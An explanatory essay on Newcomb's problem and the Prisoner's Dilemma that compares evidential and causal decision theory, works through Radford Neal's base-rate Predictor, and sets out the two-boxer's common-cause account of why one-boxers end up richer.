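# Causal explanations of one-boxing and cooperation in Newcomb-style problems

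## Newcomb's problem and what a causal explanation must account for

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A person can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable forecaster has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if they predicted that the person would take only that box. People who take only the closed box usually get $1,000,000, and people who take both usually get $1,000, even though the choice cannot change what the boxes hold. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the right choice.

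A similar pattern appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the players think alike or can predict each other, a player who cooperates tends to have a partner who cooperates too. Some theorists have responded with new theories of choice, timeless and updateless decision theory. The alternative is to use ordinary causes to explain why one-boxers and cooperators do well, such as a trait that shapes both the choice and the forecast, or a habit formed before the forecast.

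### The set-up

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a procedure. A Predictor examines each participant, forecasts whether that person will take one box or two, and fills the opaque box accordingly. The participant then enters another room, has ample time to think, and chooses either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Participants know all of this, including how accurate the Predictor is, but not what it forecast.

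| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events matters. If participants deliberated before the Predictor filled the box, their thoughts might influence the forecast, and nobody could argue that the choice came too late to matter. Neal also has each participant play only once and care only about the money, which removes any motive to build a reputation. Nozick added that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, a rule that Neal considers unmotivated.

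R is the Predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made. R is the same for both choices unless otherwise specified. At R = 0.9, nine in ten one-boxers find the million and nine in ten two-boxers find an empty box.

### Two ways of valuing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good the outcome can be expected to be, given that the act is done. In symbols:

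V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given the act, and u(A, S) is the worth of the resulting outcome, which in this problem is simply the money. With R = 0.9:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, and would do so with a far worse Predictor. For any R, one-boxing has the higher value when

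R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A Predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes: if the small prize is r times the large one, the condition becomes R > (1 + r)/2, and even a small prize of $100,000 would raise it only to 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and notes that recent authors often work with 90 or 95 per cent.

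R describes the Predictor's record with participants in general, but a chooser has to use the probability given everything he or she knows. Someone who suspects that their own case is unusual may reasonably wonder whether a record with other people applies to them. Neal therefore stipulates that nothing a participant knows should change the estimate of R, for either choice. Without that condition, the calculations above may not be right for the person choosing.

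Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it can be expected to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one formulation to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if A were performed. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), offered a version that puts the causal facts into the states themselves:

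U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on the act. The agent cannot influence which K is true, so its probability is the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If q is the participant's probability that it is full, then:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

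U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q, regardless of R. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every state of the world that the choice does not affect.

The last clause of that definition is essential. Suppose someone redraws the table with the columns "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither dominates. But because the forecast is already fixed, the participant's choice determines whether it is right, so the choice affects which column applies. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole dispute to the kind of independence required. Everyone agrees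 that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, but evidential theorists mean probabilistic independence and causal theorists mean causal independence.

The chapter also gives an argument for the causal side, in which a friend who helped fill the boxes has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it.

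Nozick distrusted the evidential sum because of a medical case, which he repeated in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic life, but he reasons that choosing it would be a sign that he has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. He concluded that an act has to influence a state, and that influencing our judgment about the state is not enough. He also cautioned, in a point later writers have often ignored, that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it,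 and that anyone who draws the parallel must explain why one case is less clear.

### Observing and intervening

Causal graphs make the difference between the two theories exact. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the former directly influences the latter. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem with a predisposition behind both the decision and the prediction. Leaving out the payoff, that gives three nodes:

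Act ← Disposition → Prediction

Neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, because the prediction is made before the participant acts and the participant never sees it. They are still correlated because they have a common cause.

Suppose that half the participants are disposed to one-box, that everyone acts as disposed, and that the Predictor reads dispositions correctly nine times in ten. An onlooker who sees a participant take one box can reason back along the causal arrow to the disposition, then forward to the prediction, and conclude that the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. Conditioning on the choice in this way reproduces EDT's figures of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

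An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes this operation for models in which an equation fixes each variable from its causes. The intervention deletes the equation for the act, substitutes the chosen value wherever the act appears in other equations, and leaves everything not downstream of the act unchanged. In his notation, a follower of EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the expected payoff among people who do a, while a follower of CDT maximises E(U(a)), the expected payoff if the act were set to a. In the example, setting the act from outside gives no evidence about the person's disposition, so the chance of a full box stays at one half either way, and the expected payoffs are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two.

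MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could in principle measure the causal quantity. Researchers would randomly assign people facing the problem to take one box or two, in a way the Predictor could not foresee, and record what they receive. Apart from chance, both groups would find the million equally often, and those told to take two boxes would leave with $1,000 more on average.

An intervention could instead change a participant's disposition before the examination. The prediction would then change too, and the expected payoffs would be 900,000 for the one-boxing disposition and 101,000 for the two-boxing disposition. Under causal reasoning, whether one-boxing pays more therefore depends on which variable the reasoner can set, and when.

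*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that CDT, by cutting its own action off from its causes, treats the action as though nothing had caused it, and so cannot recognise that some actions come from correlated decision functions. This is a fair description of the calculation, but it is less clear that it shows anyone to hold a false belief. A doctor who asks what would happen if a patient took a drug also ignores the patient's reasons for taking it, without supposing that the patient has none. Likewise, a causal theorist can believe that the act has causes, include them in the graph, and still hold that they are irrelevant to what the act brings about.

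### The Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are one. Two separated prisoners are each offered $1,000, to take or leave. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. The payoffs to one of them are:

| | Partner leaves the thousand | Partner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| I leave my thousand (cooperate) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
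| I take my thousand (defect) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis argues that this substitution is harmless by removing features of the original problem one at a time. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a forecast either, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could be used to make one. For example, the process could be a simulation that puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of the chooser's situation to see what it does. The replica can be a poor one, because the two ways of valuing an act conflict at any accuracy above 0.5005. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who faces the same choice.

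Lewis thought it rational to two-box in Newcomb's problem and to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no matter how reliable the Predictor is or how alike the prisoners are. Others think that sufficiently similar prisoners should cooperate, which Lewis regarded as the same position as one-boxing.

The equivalence needs some care, because the low threshold depends on the very unequal prizes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a more traditional prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners serve five years each if they both confess and one year each if they both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the partner serves eight. With these sentences, EDT favours silence only if a prisoner is more than two-thirds confident that the partner will choose alike. At 80 per cent confidence, for example, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence. If the prisoners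 resemble each other only slightly, there is no conflict, since both theories would have them confess.

Lewis's argument also requires that neither prisoner can affect what the other does. Players who can read each other's faces or inspect each other's plans before they act do not meet that condition. One player's cooperation may then have an ordinary causal effect on the other player, and a causal reasoner can take that effect into account.

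### What timeless and updateless theories add

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends causal graphs with nodes for the results of abstract computations. The agent regards its decision as the output of such a computation and chooses as if fixing that output wherever it occurs, both in its own act and in an accurate Predictor's model of it. Under this theory, the agent one-boxes, and suitably similar players cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Wei Dai sketched updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In the formula given in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and picks the best mapping. It then looks at what it has observed and does what the mapping prescribes. Such an agent would leave the $1,000 even if both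 boxes were transparent and it could see the million. An explanation without these theories uses only physical influences that run forward in time, and it judges each choice from the moment at which someone makes it. It can therefore include training oneself to one-box before the examination, but not reasoning in the second room as though the examination were still to come.

### Three questions, three demands

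People arguing about these cases often mix up three questions: why one-boxers end up richer, whether someone who judges acts by their effects should take one box, and why so many people take one box.

The question about riches is a factual one about a population's finances, and people who disagree about the rest of the problem can agree on the answer. Lewis accepted that one-boxers will probably get their millions, but still thought they chose wrongly. He and other two-boxers explain the riches by what the Predictor had already put in the box. What a causal reasoner should do is a normative question, and answering it from past winnings requires a further premise linking those winnings to the effects of the choice.

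Why people one-box is a psychological question, and their reasons may be good, bad or mixed. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed ways to cheat or rejected the problem's terms. These readers were volunteers, so the proportions are weak evidence about people in general. Many had worked out the expected value and the 0.5005 threshold and saw no difficulty. Some said their answer depended on when the Predictor made the forecast. If it came after they had begun to consider the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the Predictor could detect their decision. That is a causal reason for resolving to one-box, though several of those who gave it hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both.

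A causal answer to any of these questions must get three things right, the first of which is base rates. A base rate is the share of a population, or of a category within it, that one-boxes or cooperates. Many statements of the problem say only that the Predictor has been right in, say, 99 per cent of past cases, which does not determine R. If 99 participants in 100 one-box, a Predictor who fills every box without examining anyone will be right 99 per cent of the time. The lone two-boxer then leaves with $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer, and even EDT favours taking two boxes. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with seeing in 1975 that high overall accuracy does not settle the matter, and replies that one should simply stipulate the accuracy for each choice separately.

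Even with R fixed, the share of boxes that are full depends on the base rate of one-boxing. If a share b of participants one-box, the Predictor fills a fraction b × R + (1 − b) × (1 − R) of the boxes. At R = 0.9, that is 50 per cent when half the participants one-box and 82 per cent when nine in ten do. An explanation should hold across such changes, or its proponents should specify the populations to which it applies.

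A causal explanation must also account for how the Predictor succeeds. The same R could come from population statistics, a brain scan, a simulation of the participant's thoughts, or a cheat who fills the box after watching the choice, and each has its own causal graph. If the Predictor cheats, the choice determines whether the box is filled, and every theory favours taking one box. Nothing that happens in the second room influences a forecast based on statistics about age and education. Either method could be 90 per cent accurate, so an explanation that cites only the Predictor's accuracy leaves out the causal structure that determines whether the choice can affect the box.

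A causal explanation must also account for what a single decision gains. The economist William Bamberger complained in a letter to *Scientific American* that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups when they should compare the payoffs open to one individual. In the three-node example, one-boxers win $799,000 more on average than two-boxers. Setting one person's disposition before the examination makes the same difference, but setting that person's act after the examination makes a difference of $1,000 in favour of two-boxing. Anyone who claims that a causal reasoner gains by one-boxing must therefore identify something that is still open at the moment of choice and that the million causally depends on.

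## How a predictor can be accurate using base rates

A Predictor can forecast better than chance whether someone will take one box or two without special powers. If people from different backgrounds one-box at different rates, a Predictor can learn those rates and apply them to new people, much as an insurer applies accident statistics to new drivers. Neal describes in detail a procedure that uses only biographical information, crude physical measurements and a record of what similar people chose.

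### Overall accuracy and accuracy for each choice

If 95 per cent of people take both boxes, a Predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. This Predictor always leaves the opaque box empty, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, an article that first appeared in 1975, argued that a problem which specifies only overall accuracy has no determinate solution. Some algebra shows why. Let R₁ be the Predictor's accuracy among one-boxers, R₂ the accuracy among two-boxers, and b the share of people who one-box. Then:

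overall accuracy = b × R₁ + (1 − b) × R₂

EDT, however, favours one-boxing when R₁ × 1,000,000 > (1 − R₂) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which simplifies to

R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

If only 5 per cent of people one-box, a Predictor can have an overall accuracy of 0.95 with any value of R₁ from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy does not show whether this condition holds. A Predictor who ignores the participants and predicts one-boxing for a random share p of them has R₁ = p and R₂ = 1 − p. These add up to 1, so such a Predictor never gives EDT a reason to take one box, however high the overall accuracy.

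Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, avoids this difficulty by describing a predictor who is right about 60 per cent of the time, both for people who take the costly option and for those who refuse it. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, instead imagine a game show whose host announces that an oracle, Cassandra, is correct 99 per cent of the time. They then assume that 99 per cent of one-boxers receive the million, which does not follow from what the host says. They also require that Cassandra's success be no accident, but this alone does not rule out her relying on base rates. If two-boxing were a stable habit in the population, always predicting it would succeed reliably too. They exclude that strategy by also assuming that Cassandra picks up signs of what each player will do.

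### Forecasting by category

Neal's Predictor uses the categories people belong to as signs of how they will choose. Groups differ on average in almost everything. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from other people in how often they see films and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they one-boxed at exactly the same rate as everyone else. Three groups that reportedly lean towards one box appear in the title of the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, although opinions about a hypothetical case are weaker evidence than choices made for real money.

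Broad groups usually contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so the Predictor combines attributes to form narrower ones. Neal's example uses birth in North America, having taken a philosophy course, height below 180 cm and brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Each participant either has or lacks each attribute, which gives 16 categories. An attribute can help the Predictor without influencing the choice. Height probably has little effect on how anyone reasons, but shorter people are more often women, and women and men might choose differently.

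Consider an example of Neal's with only two categories, here called X and Y. Four-fifths of the population belong to X, where 5 per cent would take one box. The other fifth belong to Y, where 55 per cent would. Among 1,000 typical participants, the numbers are:

| | Would take one box | Would take two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category X | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Category Y | 110 | 90 | 200 |
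| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious rule is to predict the majority choice in each category, which is two-boxing in X and one-boxing in Y. The Predictor is then correct for 110 of the 150 one-boxers (an accuracy of 0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894).

To make the two accuracies equal, the Predictor has to randomise. Suppose it still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in Y, but also for 13.9 per cent of the people in X, picked at random. On average, it then correctly predicts between five and six more one-boxers, which raises its accuracy for one-boxers to 0.770. It also fills the box for about 106 of the two-boxers in X, which lowers its accuracy for two-boxers to 0.770. With these categories and rates, no rule that is equally accurate for both choices has a higher accuracy.

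| Rule | Accuracy for one-boxers | Accuracy for two-boxers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast two boxes for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Forecast the majority choice in each category | 0.733 | 0.894 | 0.87 |
| Randomise within X | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.77 |

A Predictor who meets the conditions of Newcomb's problem is right less often than one who never looks at the participants. But unlike the blanket rule, the randomising rule makes evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) conflict. At an accuracy of R = 0.77, EDT gives one-boxing an expected value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000, while CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000.

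For any number of categories, let wᵢ be the share of the population in category i, qᵢ the share of that category who would one-box, and pᵢ the probability with which the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for its members. The Predictor needs values of pᵢ between 0 and 1 that satisfy both of these equations:

R₁ = Σ wᵢqᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢqᵢ = R

R₂ = Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = R

The denominators are the shares of one-boxers and two-boxers in the whole population. The numerators are the shares who one-box and two-box as forecast.

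Dividing by those totals removes the overall base rate. The result then depends on how differently one-boxers and two-boxers are spread over the categories. In the example, 73 per cent of the one-boxers belong to Y, compared with 11 per cent of the two-boxers. A Predictor could do equally well in a population with far fewer one-boxers, as long as each group was spread over the categories in the same way.

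The equations can also require forecasts that look perverse. In another of Neal's examples, all the one-boxers belong to a category that makes up a tenth of the population, and 40 per cent of that category one-box. The Predictor can achieve an accuracy of 0.941 for both one-boxers and two-boxers by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1 per cent of the category and for nobody outside it. It therefore fills the opaque box for nearly everyone in the category, even though most of them take both boxes.

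### Estimating the rates

The Predictor can find the shares wᵢ by sampling the population and counting. The one-boxing rates qᵢ are harder to find, because what people say they would do hypothetically may not match what they would do with a million dollars at stake. In Neal's solution, the Predictor deceives a large sample of people into believing they face a real Newcomb problem and observes what they choose. Since the Predictor does not yet have the data to forecast well, this requires fake evidence of past success, perhaps from people bribed to testify that the Predictor was right about them.

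Simple counting is impractical with many attributes, because twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, and the Predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to estimate the rate of one-boxing in each. Neal suggests a statistical model in which only pairs of attributes interact, which reduces the number of quantities to estimate from about two million to 231. Such a model is at best approximately true, so the Predictor could use it just to sort people into about ten bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, and then measure the actual rate in each band with a new sample.

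People's choices may also depend on how accurate they believe the Predictor to be. Suppose the Predictor tells its sample that R is 0.7, but can predict the people who believe this with an accuracy of only 0.65. It then cannot run a real Newcomb problem with R = 0.7. If it announces 0.65 instead, behaviour may change again. The Predictor has to announce an accuracy that it can achieve among people who believe the announcement. If it could be more accurate than that, it can replace some of its forecasts with coin tosses until its accuracy falls to the announced figure.

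Neal admits that such a search might fail. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might be predictable with only 0.65 accuracy, people told 0.65 with only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5, where the forecasts are worthless. He thinks this is unlikely. A lower announced accuracy would probably lead more people to take both boxes, but he sees little reason for it to make them less predictable. The equations partly support him, since accuracy depends on how one-boxers and two-boxers are spread over the categories rather than on how many there are. But nobody has run the experiment, and the few people who still one-boxed at a low announced accuracy might be spread too evenly across the categories to be identified.

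Once the Predictor has found a self-consistent accuracy R, it can begin the real games. It may still have to show the first participants some false evidence, because it has no genuine record yet. Later participants can rely on a true record, so their belief that the Predictor has accuracy R is correct and justified.

### When the accuracy applies to the person choosing

A true record with other people is not enough. Neal's condition that nothing a participant knows should change the estimate of R can be written as

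P(correct | one box, E) = P(correct | two boxes, E) = R

where E is everything the participant knows when choosing. Whether it holds depends on what participants know about themselves and about the Predictor's method.

Suppose that a participant knows both her category and the probability p with which the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the forecast:

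P(full | one box, E) = P(full | two boxes, E) = p

For participants who know the rule and their own category, EDT values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, as CDT does, and the problem disappears. In the two-category example, such members of Y know that the opaque box is full, and those who two-box receive $1,001,000. Such members of X expect the box to be empty 86 per cent of the time, whatever they choose. The figure of 0.770 is still correct for participants in general, but these people can't use it to infer the effect or significance of their own choices.

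The game show that Viger and colleagues describe illustrates the same point, although they meant it as an argument for one-boxing. A single parent of three takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates scoff at the parent's choice. Cassandra has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that at least she did not leave with nothing. Neal argues in response that she is right. She knows the only fact Cassandra used, and she can tell from her classmates' scorn that philosophy students usually take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, almost as if both boxes were transparent.

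Neal then changes the story so that the student is new to philosophy, used to work in military intelligence, and has not heard what her classmates think about the problem. If she considers herself typical of philosophy students, her choice is now evidence of what they generally do, and therefore of what Cassandra forecast. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, her choice may not be evidence of the forecast, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without any skill at forecasting former intelligence officers.

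The condition holds exactly for participants who have no idea which category they belong to. Such ignorance is implausible if the categories depend on age or birthplace, but plausible if they depend on brain volume or gene variants. In the example, someone in this position starts with a 0.2 probability of belonging to Y. Taking one box raises that to 0.733, and taking two lowers it to 0.106. Combined with the Predictor's rule, these figures give a 0.770 probability that the forecast is correct, whichever choice the person makes. The result holds even if the participant knows all the shares, rates and forecasting probabilities.

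Some people fall in between, knowing their category but not how its members tend to choose. Their own choice is evidence about the one-boxing rate in their category, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates how accurate they should think the Predictor is when R = 0.7 and when, before they learned R, every possible rate seemed equally likely to them. If there are two categories of equal size, the answer is exactly 0.7 for both choices, because nothing distinguishes the categories. If the categories hold 80 and 20 per cent of the population, members of the larger should put the Predictor's accuracy at 0.717 and members of the smaller at 0.631.

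Stronger expectations can have much larger effects. In one of Neal's cases, a member of the smaller category begins by suspecting that people in both categories lean towards two-boxing. This person should put the Predictor's accuracy at 0.769 after taking one box but only 0.287 after taking two, so a two-boxer in this position should expect to find the million. That violates Neal's condition, but EDT still favours one-boxing, by about $769,000 to $714,000, because the two accuracies add up to 1.056, which is above 1.001. The two theories can therefore disagree even when the Predictor's accuracy differs greatly between the two choices.

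Private knowledge is the most serious threat to the condition. Participants know many things about themselves that no questionnaire covers, including how their deliberation is going. Someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that the Predictor, who knows only their category, could have foreseen it. Neal models this by further dividing participants by a trait that they can observe and the Predictor cannot. If half the population has the trait, and participants have no expectations about its effect, R stays at 0.7 for everyone. If 80 per cent have it, those with the trait should put the accuracy at about 0.735, and those without it at about 0.562. People who know that they are unusual should therefore trust the Predictor's record less, but in this example EDT still recommends that they take one box.

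A decision to randomise can also be private knowledge. Suppose that half the participants decide to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the Predictor can tell these groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of anyone's randomising. It will be right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full, and that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000.

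The Predictor can reduce these problems by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that traits unusual in the population are common within them. A higher R also helps. Participants can easily suspect that they belong to the exceptional tenth of the population when R is 0.9, but it is much harder for them to believe they are special cases when R is 0.9999. Neal argues, however, that categories could not give accuracy that high, and that a Predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts to achieve it.

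### Whether anyone could face the problem

Several philosophers have denied that Newcomb's problem could arise. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that the situation, as its inventors intended it, "simply cannot occur". *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes this remark with approval. In 2014 Arif Ahmed called even a version with a 90 per cent accurate Predictor science fiction that no real person would ever face. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, points out that he does accept some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic cases of the same kind.

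José Luis Bermúdez objects more specifically, in a 2018 essay, that no real example is a Newcomb problem, because he counts a decision as one only if EDT and CDT give conflicting advice. People may face choices that look similar. Gallow mentions voters who take their own turnout as a sign that like-minded people are voting, and Calvinists who take resisting temptation as a sign that God has already chosen them for heaven. But Bermúdez thinks that someone in such a position could learn everything relevant about the hidden state before choosing, for example by noticing their own desires. The choice would then provide no further evidence, so P(S | A) would equal P(S) and EDT would agree with CDT. He challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could have the probabilities that the problem requires.

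Neal presents his category Predictor as an answer to that challenge. Participants can fully know their own desires without knowing their category or how its members choose, and a Predictor who wants a valid experiment can withhold that information. Since they all want the money and have the same information about the set-up, their choices differ because they reason differently. Participants who are still thinking do not yet know where their reasoning will lead, so they can still learn something from their decision.

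Bermúdez could reply that fully rational people, who know their own beliefs and desires and know that they maximise expected utility, would already know what they were going to choose. Neal answers that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, leaving the Predictor nothing to do. The problem requires participants who are trying to be rational but may be mistaken, and decades of disagreement among decision theorists suggest that there are many such people. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* adds that decision theory does not require people to know their own desires, only to choose the act that is best given their actual beliefs and desires.

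thiagovscoelho's objection would apply to any Predictor. The post argues that a participant can know that the choice will match the forecast only by knowing both, or by knowing of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses deliberation, there is no real decision to make. If deliberation can still change the outcome, the participant can no longer be confident of a match. But people often have good evidence that a forecast will probably be right without knowing either the forecast or the outcome. Someone who has not seen tomorrow's weather forecast can still expect it to be correct if the forecaster has a good record. And the record in Neal's scheme comes from people who had ample time to deliberate, so it already includes whatever effect deliberation has on accuracy.

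*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* argues that a person faces a Newcomb problem as long as they believe someone has predicted their choice, even if nobody has, so there may be a simpler way to create one. In its example, an experimenter tells a volunteer that a pill is stopping new memories from forming for a few minutes, and that the volunteer took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $1,000 if the volunteer took only that box yesterday, and nothing otherwise. All winnings go to the volunteer's favourite charity. The volunteer has already watched the experimenter succeed with other people, who could be paid actors. In this story, the Predictor doesn't need population statistics, because the forecast is based on one earlier choice by the same person.

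Neal does not expect anyone to carry out his scheme, which would be expensive and unethical, and he accepts that only an experiment could show whether participants' private knowledge would spoil it. He only needs people to be able to imagine the case easily, without supposing anything fantastic, so that they can ask what a person in it should do. He thinks that person should take both boxes.

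## The two-boxer's explanation: a common cause makes one-boxers rich

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money. They argue that a common cause, such as a trait, an upbringing or a habit of reasoning, leads to both the forecast and the choice. On this account, one-boxers are rich because of the kind of people they were when the Predictor examined them, and they would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes.

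### Splitting the gap

At R = 0.9, the $799,000 gap between one-boxers and two-boxers has two parts. One-boxers are more likely to find the opaque box full, with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, which is worth $800,000. From this they lose the $1,000 they leave behind. For any accuracy R:

gap = (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The gap is zero at R = 0.5005, which is also where EDT changes its advice.

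The table below gives average winnings for each combination of disposition and act, assuming that the Predictor responds only to the disposition.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to one-box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Disposed to two-box | $100,000 | $101,000 |

In these terms, Bamberger objected that one-boxers compare the top left figure with the bottom right. A participant who has already left the examination room can only choose between figures in the same row, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either row, whatever the base rate of one-boxing.

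If everyone acts on their disposition, the other two cells are empty, and a one-boxer may object that two-boxers are relying on imaginary people. But the randomised trial MacDermott and colleagues describe would fill those cells, so the figures have a definite meaning even if nobody has collected them.

The forum post *Why one-box?* describes the split as between winning agents and winning decisions. A two-boxer can agree that one-boxing agents win, but credit a decision only with the winnings it causes. Some readers replied that a decision comes from the agent's type, so nobody can be one type at the examination and then act like the other. One added that two-boxers would drop the distinction if a daughter's life were at stake instead of a million dollars. That reply is weak, because raising the stakes doesn't give the choice any more influence over the box. The point about types is more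 serious, but it is close to the objection that CDT treats acts as uncaused, and the same reply applies. People can sensibly compare their options while accepting that their choice has causes.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers can foresee that people who reason as they do will usually leave with $1,000. A theory of rational choice that predictably makes its followers poorer seems flawed.

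Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took this moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to develop CDT and had argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally. A perfect Predictor would not change this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel's argument that even if the prediction is certain to be right, a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes.

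Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept the moral too. If a Predictor could penalise the followers of any theory, being poor would not count against CDT in particular. He imagined a Predictor who changes sides and announces that from now on it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. There are three possibilities:

- If one-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard, the Predictor leaves the million for expected one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
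- If two-boxing is irrational by that standard, the Predictor leaves the million for expected two-boxers, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT ranks the choices equally, neither is irrational and the Predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT does not rank them equally.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such Predictor can exist. Once participants know which choice the Predictor rewards, EDT recommends that choice. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone could openly and reliably enrich the irrational. Lewis concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff.

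*Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is correct. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which the two-boxer, Chloe, concludes that the mark of a rational person is creating wealth over the long run, not having it. By this measure, two-boxers in Newcomb's problem would get credit for the extra $1,000, and nobody would get credit for a million that was already in the box. One-boxers could reply that the measure already assumes the causal view.

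### The smoking lesion

To avoid simply repeating themselves, two-boxers appeal to cases in which almost everyone ignores a correlation that they know is not causal. The most discussed is the smoking lesion, a fictional case in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Susan knows this, and she would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer.

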